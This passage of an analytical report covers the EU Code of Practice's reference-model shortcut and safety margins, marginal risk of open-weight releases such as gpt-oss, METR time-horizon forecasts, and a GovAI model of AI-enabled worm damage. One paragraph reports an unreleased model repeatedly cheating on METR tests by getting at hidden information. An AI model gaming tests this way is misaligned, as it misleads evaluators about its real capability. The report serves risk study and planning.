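A competitor's model will seldom qualify, because a company must know enough about the model it uses for comparison. The Code presumes that a company knows its own models well enough. It extends this presumption to another company's model only if the company making the comparison has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. Companies do not normally give competitors the parameters of a closed model. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, but the company making the comparison may still lack details of how the developer trained it.

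#### What the new model has to match

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if it meets these conditions:

- After identifying the model's risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On light-weight benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
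- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk materially higher.

If OpenAI had wanted to use o3 as the reference for gpt-oss, the biology and hacking scores in its study would have come close to qualifying. But the chapter lists how easily a model's guardrails can be removed, and how a company releases the model, among the sources of risk. Anyone can remove the guardrails of gpt-oss, so it would probably have failed the last condition whatever its scores.

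#### Which duties fall away

| Duty | Does it apply to a similarly safe model? |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | No |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | No |
| New report to the AI Office every six months | No, if the model qualifies for every risk the company identified |
| Public summary of the report | No |
| The company's own identification and analysis of risks | Yes |
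| First report to the AI Office, with reasons for using the shortcut | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Yes |

Judging a new model by comparison with another mostly removes scrutiny by outsiders, which is a questionable omission. In the gpt-oss case, outsiders asked for better training material, got an unreliable test corrected and pointed out that the threshold was secret. A company that reuses an assessment of its own earlier model may also carry over a mistake that outside evaluators would be most likely to notice.

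If the reference model later loses its status, for example because evidence emerges that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or carry out everything it had skipped.

### Safety margins

One of the Code's two rules on safety margins applies whenever a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company must leave a margin for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people may get around. The chapter also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, so a company that has underestimated its models before should leave a wider margin. Companies must describe their margins to the AI Office, and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

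Under the other rule, a company that compares a new model with a reference model must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

Neither rule comes with a number, but for measurement error a planner can work one out. Suppose both models score around 30% on a test of 52 questions, the number that Wallace and colleagues used for unpublished protocols. Each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 52), or about 6.4 points, and the difference between the two scores has one of about 9. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable than the reference, the company would need it to score about 15 points lower. With 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points would do. (This treats the two results as independent. If both models answer the same questions, the margin can usually be somewhat smaller.)

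Under a safety margin, noise counts against the new model, because a test too small to detect a difference cannot rule one out. People usually read noisy results the opposite way. Wallace and colleagues, for example, describe the modified gpt-oss as within noise of the other open-weight models on one biology test, and count that towards the conclusion that it adds little risk. The test-then-pool method had the same weakness at the insurance office.

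The Code can be read both ways. A score within a "negligible" margin of error can count as equal, but the company must also leave a wide margin to allow for that error. The AI Office could settle this by stating how confident a company must be that its new model is no more capable than the one it is compared with, and how large a difference the company may ignore.

### Whether anyone has used the shortcut

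The Act's obligations for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026).

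No provider is publicly known to have claimed that a model is similarly safe. This is weak evidence that none has, because a provider gives its reasons to the AI Office, not to the public, and need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies. CSET criticised the limited publication in July 2025, when the Code was new.

Martino Lena argues that companies still partly define for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy might have helped METR, which was asking OpenAI about a choice of this kind.

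### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

OpenAI also wanted to know how much danger gpt-oss would add beyond that of the open-weight models people could already download. This added danger is the marginal risk of a release, as distinct from the absolute risk the model poses. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do so little about an open-weight model after releasing it.

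The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell within weeks, while OpenAI was still assessing it, because other companies released their models first. OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, the only open-weight rival SecureBio tested. SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger than R1. Then two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. On most biology tests, at least one open-weight model now scored about as well as the released gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

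One result doesn't fit that conclusion. On the unpublished protocols, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models, even before OpenAI modified it. But OpenAI didn't give the other models the extra training or the browser, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

Comparing each new model with those already available can let total risk rise in small steps. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, a score of 50 would be unacceptable, and everyone regards a gain of 3 points as insignificant. Four companies then release models that score 43, 46, 49 and 52. Each can truthfully say that it added almost nothing to what people could already download, but together they have raised the best available score past 50. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say that developers of open-weight models should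 also consider absolute risk.

The same drift could occur within one company under the EU's rule if each new model becomes the reference for the next. The rule is unclear about whether a model that used the shortcut has completed the "full" assessment that a reference needs. Either way, the company must still find every model's risks acceptable by its own criteria, which provides some protection. But CSET notes that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

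Another provision of the Code depends entirely on marginal risk. A company need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, whether or not the downloadable model is safe. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than a free one, but it also means that each stronger open-weight release exempts more models.

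There is still a good case for judging marginal risk, because a decision about a release should depend on what the release changes. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model that is just as easy to use, holding back another one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of the benefits. For example, the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, and a clinic can run it on its own computers when privacy or cost rules out a commercial service. Once one company had released a model above the risk limit, a rule based only on absolute risk would still forbid every other such release, even of models that gave attackers nothing new.

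Comparisons also save scarce expertise. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At 20 days each, evaluating 200 models once for each of the four risks would take a single team 16,000 working days, or about 64 years. Qualified evaluators would do more good by concentrating on models that might be more dangerous than their predecessors.

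However, equal test scores do not guarantee that the marginal risk is zero. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may also differ in how easy they are to modify and run, and in how often they make things up. A model that scores no higher than other models but runs on much cheaper hardware gives more people access to the same ability.

A developer can avoid the drift when judging marginal risk by keeping the baseline fixed. In the example, it could compare every new model with the 40 points available at the start and allow a total rise of 5. The model that scores 43 would pass, but the one that scores 46 would fail, even if another developer had released a model scoring 43 in the meantime. A less careful competitor might still release a model that scores 46, and the developer would then have to decide whether withholding its own model still prevents any harm.

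## Forecasting capability in one field from a trend measured in another

A council setting its cyber defence budget for 2028 has to plan for models that nobody has trained yet, so it can't compare them with older ones. Planners in this position usually extend a trend, and most of them use METR's chart of how long a task AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox says the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

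Almost all the tasks behind the chart involve software, so planners in other fields who use it are borrowing two parameters from software: the level (the length of tasks that models can complete now) and the doubling time (how long that length takes to double).

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

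chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 20% chance on one that takes 8 hours. Its 80% time horizon is then 30 minutes.

The number describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

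METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. The professionals timed on them have about five years of experience on average but have never seen the project before, so METR compares a 2-hour task to two hours of a new hire's work. Someone who knows the project would need less time.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

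### Which years to fit

That "perhaps" makes an enormous difference to a forecast. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and recalculated the trend. The table shows what each estimate implies for a model that can do one-hour tasks today:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025, old tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times | 12 hours |
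| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times | 21 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times | 295 hours |

The slowest and fastest estimates differ 25-fold after two years. The middle two rows cover the same years and differ only because METR changed the tasks. That change lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

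In 2025 the natural choice was 207 days as the central estimate, because it covered the longest record, and about 89 days as the bounding value. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), allows a rough test of these values. Faisal (2026), relaying The Information's account in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update puts the length of tasks that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete at about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

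GPT-5 came out 13 months before Astra and had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on the January tasks. From there, a 207-day doubling time predicts 13 hours for Astra and an 89-day one predicts 75. A work week is 40. (The tasks changed again in between, so this is only a rough check.)

The 207-day doubling time is therefore no longer suitable as the central estimate. For the next year or so, a planner would do better to use about four months, which is eightfold growth a year. The 89-day figure still works as a bounding value for anyone who has to be ready in case AI improves quickly, such as the council with its cyber defences. For a company that plans to replace staff with AI, the bounding value is 207 days, because its risk is that the models will come too late.

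For forecasts several years ahead, the slower figure deserves more weight again. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the January figures, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest of the budget. A 3.6-month doubling time is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so that slowdown had not appeared by November.

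Forecasts from long trends have also been far too low. One research group measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning, using data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the group estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though the model is close to the top of what the test can measure.

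A planner might go further and assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's internal capability index (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

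This is weak evidence for a faster forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times and warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also covers only one company, which was partly catching up with its rivals.

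### Other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested whether the trend carries over by estimating time horizons on benchmarks from other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR had to use a cruder method because many of these benchmarks come with less detailed results, and it considers much of the data less robust than its own.

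The trends were again exponential and similar, but the horizon lengths were very different. METR now expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So the doubling time is safer to borrow from another field than the horizon length.

An error in the starting level mainly shifts the forecast date. Suppose AI's time horizon in some kind of office work is a hundredth of its horizon in software. It has to double 6.6 times to reach today's software horizon, which takes a little over two years if it doubles every four months and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. A planner who assumed the two horizons were equal would expect the capability now.

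The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a separate series for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for these was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models were above both trends, as the institute reported that May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Over two years, the institute's first estimate for cyberattacks implies eightfold growth and its second implies 34-fold growth. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or about 4.3 months. In this case, a council that had borrowed METR's rate for software would have come closer to the later results than one that relied on the institute's first estimate. A short local series can easily mislead. But METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so the source and target overlapped, and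 this result gives little reason to expect a borrowed rate to work as well in a field such as nursing.

Knowing what drives a trend helps predict where it will carry over. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The software trend is therefore likely to be a better guide to fields with checkable answers than to fields that depend on judgement.

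METR's November update includes some tasks that consist mostly of judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers didn't find any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, when a year earlier every model was clearly below it, but a planner can't estimate a doubling time from a handful of such grades. There is currently no measured trend to apply to this kind of work, so a forecast needs a very wide range.

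### A laboratory's own work

Even within software, AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on daily work than on test tasks. METR's best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. In September, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on tasks from its own researchers in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used the paper's chart for January to July to estimate an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, roughly a twelfth of METR's figure.

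The two numbers measure different things, however. The largest known difference is in how long people take to do the tasks. METR timed people new to the project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that experts in a particular area may be up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. Dividing 3 hours 6 minutes by ten gives about 19 minutes, so this difference in speed alone could account for nearly the whole gap.

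Several other differences also make agents likely to succeed less often in real work than in METR's tests. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or the tools it depends on break. METR removes such problems from its tests as far as it can. It also scores most results automatically, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's figure is for the best model it has tested, while OpenAI's covers the work its staff chose to hand over. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

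The 15-minute figure is still more relevant for a planner who wants to know what an agent will do in an office like OpenAI's, because it reflects the vague instructions and broken tools that are part of real work.

Naam's November time horizons are 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's upwards for impossible tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high, and concludes that the gap is growing. Part of that growth is an artefact, because METR had not measured those models. The higher figures come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons, at about five points per doubling. A planner who uses the rule extrapolates twice, from the index to METR's tasks and from those tasks to real work.

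#### How fast the real horizon grows

OpenAI's update of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), contains enough to check the trend. The success rates below also appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The horizons come from putting METR's type of curve through the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

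| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not far from METR's rate. The 80% horizon hardly moved, and at that pace it would take about a year and a half to double.

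The 80% horizons are much less certain, because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be 10 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR says its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, but that similarity seems to be specific to its tasks and not to hold for real work.

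One likely reason is that the kind of task matters as much as its length. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and on 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. If an agent cannot do some kinds of work, it will fail even short tasks of those kinds, and its overall success rate can stay below 80% even if it completes very long tasks of other kinds.

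OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. A manager who plans around the announcement without knowing the success rate will assign far too few people to check the work.

#### Trials with developers

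A planner may care more about how much time an agent saves than about what it can finish alone. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly choosing which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

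The best models at the time were capable by METR's measure, with horizons of one to two hours on its own software tasks, but they didn't help people who already knew the code they were working on.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a second trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand, which removed some of the cases where AI helps most. The first trial's 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the second trial is too distorted to provide a good central estimate.

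The developers' wrong impressions are a reason to be cautious about surveys, which are much cheaper than trials. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR treated this as very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was faster by a factor of about two.

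### Weak points in METR's numbers

METR's January set has few long tasks, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in May 2026. The November set includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates because very few people have done the tasks.

Running a model several times on each task does little to make up for a shortage of tasks, because the model often gets the same result every time. METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a set has only ten tasks longer than 16 hours, a success rate of around 50% on them can have a margin of error of up to about 31 percentage points, even with six runs per task.

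The human times are a further source of error. METR treats them as exact, although some come from only a few people, and it leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would shift a forecast by about five months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

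An extra hour of human time also doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so any trend that includes those years probably exaggerates how fast they were improving. Still, the doubling time stayed short afterwards, in the harder range.

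A newer problem is that models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in a test. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model did so repeatedly by getting at hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them, but the measured horizon depends on how they do it. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 eight-hour tasks, 4 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if those 4 count as passes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if the reviewers drop them. On a curve with b = 1, the 50% horizon is then 12 hours, 5.3 hours or 8 hours. Counting them as failures makes sense for a planner who wants useful work. For someone worried about what a model could do if it tried, 5.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those 4 tasks honestly.

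Most planners need much higher reliability than any of these horizons describe. The insurance office hoped for a failure rate of 2%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the same curve gives a 98% horizon of about 10 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. These figures extrapolate the curve far beyond the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. An office whose claims take a clerk ten minutes each would learn more from running the agent on a few hundred claims than from extrapolating the curve.

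## Past computer worms as a guide to AI-assisted attacks

The council with a cyber defence budget can use a trend in hacking ability to judge how fast AI is improving, but not how much damage the attacks would do. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, estimate the damage from one kind of attack, the computer worm. They draw mainly on two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya.

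A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, and they count only economic damage.

### Two worms from one leak

Amateurs used to release worms regularly. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, 13 of them from before 2005. Email filters and regular software updates then made worms much harder to spread, and his list has none between 2009 and 2016.

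In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published secret hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within about two months, North Korea had apparently used them in the WannaCry worm, and Russia had used them in the NotPetya worm.

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. The tools included what they call elite exploits, meaning code that can remotely take control of a widely used kind of computer without its user doing anything. Major worms reappeared as soon as outsiders had such code, which suggests that a lack of it normally holds attackers back. This is supported by the prices that brokers offer when buying elite exploits for governments, which range from $1 million to $7 million each. They would hardly pay that much if thousands of hackers could write them.

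The leak is also some evidence against this view. Anyone could download the tools, and they stayed useful for about three months, until most organisations had installed the updates that blocked them. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey estimated that there are about a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals. None of them released a significant worm. Either three months was too short, or the rest of the work is also too hard for most hackers.

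### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers and NotPetya about 670,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion, which would make them perhaps the costliest cyberattacks ever.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one estimate with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues. It adds the losses of eight companies outside Ukraine ($1.8 billion) to the revenue lost by firms further down their supply chains ($7.3 billion), which comes to about $12 billion in 2026 prices. This may be too high, because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all of Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. Adjusting for Ukraine raises it to about $17 billion. Halstead and Righetti also started from a claim by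 Ukraine's finance minister that the worm had cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, which gave only $2.6 billion.

The figure for WannaCry is weaker still. At NotPetya's cost per infection, about $17,000, WannaCry would have cost $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti take this as an upper limit, since WannaCry did less harm to each machine. Their $1 billion comes from scaling up a study that found £6 million of losses in English hospitals. But the British health department's own estimate was £92 million. If WannaCry had hit the whole world economy as hard as it hit the English health service, the two estimates would imply a total of $4.4 billion or $68 billion. (The health service was one of the best-known victims, so that assumption is probably too pessimistic.)

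These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, and the records for older worms are even less reliable. At a 2003 congressional hearing, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Both worms could have done far more damage. A researcher found and triggered WannaCry's kill switch after about seven hours. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Both worms also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed one to two months earlier, so many potential victims had probably installed the update.

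Halstead and Righetti ask what the worms would have cost in 2017 without these limits. British officials did something similar when they based a scenario for a more severe digital outage on the 2024 outage.

| Method | Worst-case damage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let WannaCry spread for 2 to 13 more hours at the same pace | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Nobody reacts |
| Apply Ukraine's loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world | $408 billion | Relies on the minister's unverified claim |
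| Replace 5% of the world's computers at $500 each | $50 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Use scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | The basis for the lost revenue is unclear |

(Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion for the replacement of computers, but 100 million computers at $500 each cost $50 billion.)

The range in the first row is so wide because WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours, so the result depends almost entirely on when the planner assumes the spread stops. At that rate, $2 billion of damage would have grown to $100 billion in just under seven hours, and to more than $500 billion three hours after that.

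Halstead and Righetti therefore use their judgement to reduce the highest results. Companies would have disconnected their machines, which makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. The damage would also have grown more slowly than the number of infections, because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They think this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible.

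The Lloyd's scenarios show how much this second adjustment matters. In the mildest scenario, a worm encrypts about 30 million computers and causes $85 billion of damage, or $2,800 per computer. At NotPetya's $17,000 per infection, the damage would be $510 billion.

A hundred billion dollars is thus a reasonable upper bound for the cost of a worm in 2017, though it rests on judgement as much as on data. It is too high to be a good central estimate for the next worm, since the two real ones cost a tenth and a hundredth as much.

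### Capability, willingness and damage

To get from the damage of one attack to the expected damage per year, Halstead and Righetti need the chance that an attack happens. They divide possible attackers into five classes. For each, they estimate the chance that its members are able to release such a worm and the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class in a year. Then

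expected damage = (1 − the product of (1 − p) over all classes) × damage per attack.

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. This covers only the first major attack of the year, because later ones are harder to predict. The first might inspire imitators or prompt everyone to improve their defences.

The table gives the authors' median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. They split capability into developing the exploits and doing everything else. The last column is the product of the other three.

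| Class | Can develop the exploits | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of about 10, such as criminal groups | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Less powerful states, such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

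Together these give about a 4.2% chance of an attack per year, nearly all of it from states. Few actors have both the ability and the desire to attack.

AI could change the second part. Halstead and Righetti define a condition they call Elite Exploit Uplift. It holds if a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI models lets 25% of individual professionals develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Unless they state otherwise, they also assume the models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

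Under this condition, they estimate that the expected damage from a first attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide intervals. A simplified version of the model shows how such estimates arise. Suppose AI raises the exploit figure for individual professionals from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. Their chance of attacking becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%, and the total rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. If every attack did $100 billion of damage, the expected damage would rise by $1.6 billion a year.

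If AI also helps these hackers with the rest of the work and raises that figure from 8% to 50%, the total chance becomes about 14% and the expected damage rises by about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti think such help is likely because both parts of the work depend on general coding ability. A company that tests its model only for exploits would therefore miss help that could change the result sixfold.

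The model also treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so 25% becomes the chance that the whole class can do it. In reality, 25% of a class of 10,000 hackers would be 2,500 capable people. If there is an 85% chance that at least one hacker in the class is willing, and willingness occurs at random, an average of 1.9 hackers will be willing. If each has a 2% chance of being able to do all the work (25% × 8%), the chance of an attack is 3.7%, about twice the model's 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

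### The survey

With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti put the same questions to cybersecurity experts and to superforecasters, people who have done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded, and a second wave that winter had 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. The experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents got a 16-page summary without Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and could not discuss their answers with each other.

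The groups agreed that elite exploits are much harder to develop than the rest of a worm. They disagreed most about the willingness of states and the capability of the middle classes. The medians for willingness also differ enormously for criminal teams:

| Chance that at least one member is willing | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
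| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about 10 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Less powerful states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti base their low figure for criminal teams on the record of past worms. Some of these teams could have released a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but none did, probably because the police would have pursued them. One team built the Conficker worm, but it spread so widely and attracted so much attention that the team never used it for a major attack.

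The record also allows a rough test of the other estimates. Multiplying each group's medians through the model, again without AI progress, gives an annual chance of an attack of about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, compared with the authors' 4%. Johansmeyer lists no major worm from 2018 to 2023. Six years without one would have a 6% chance at the experts' rate, 17% at the superforecasters' and 77% at the authors'. This favours the lower figures, but not decisively, because multiplying medians is crude, the experts' medians come from four people, and the respondents were thinking of 2026, when states may be more willing to attack than they were in 2018.

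Halstead and Righetti also asked for direct estimates of the overall risk, in case their model had the wrong structure. If AI met the condition, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These direct estimates are much higher than the historical average. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $0.7 billion a year averaged over 2009 to 2023. Even if the respondents thought AI would raise expected annual damage fivefold to just $20 billion, that implies a baseline of $4 billion. Both figures can be right if most of the expected damage comes from attacks worse than any so far, since a 4% annual chance of a $100 billion worm alone adds $4 billion a year. But in that case the respondents based their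 estimates mostly on the hypothetical worst case and very little on recorded damage.

### How well 2017 represents the next attack

The two worms that appeared in one year came from the same leak, so they count as one event. One event in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023 gives a rate of about 4% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 21%.

The model does not account for such a common cause. With the paper's figures, the chance that both classes of state attack in the same year is 1.3% × 2.9%, or about 1 in 2,700, yet both did in 2017. This omission has little effect on the estimated chance of a first attack, but it could greatly affect the estimate of a year's total damage. An open-weight model that could write elite exploits would be another common cause, because everyone could download it on the same day.

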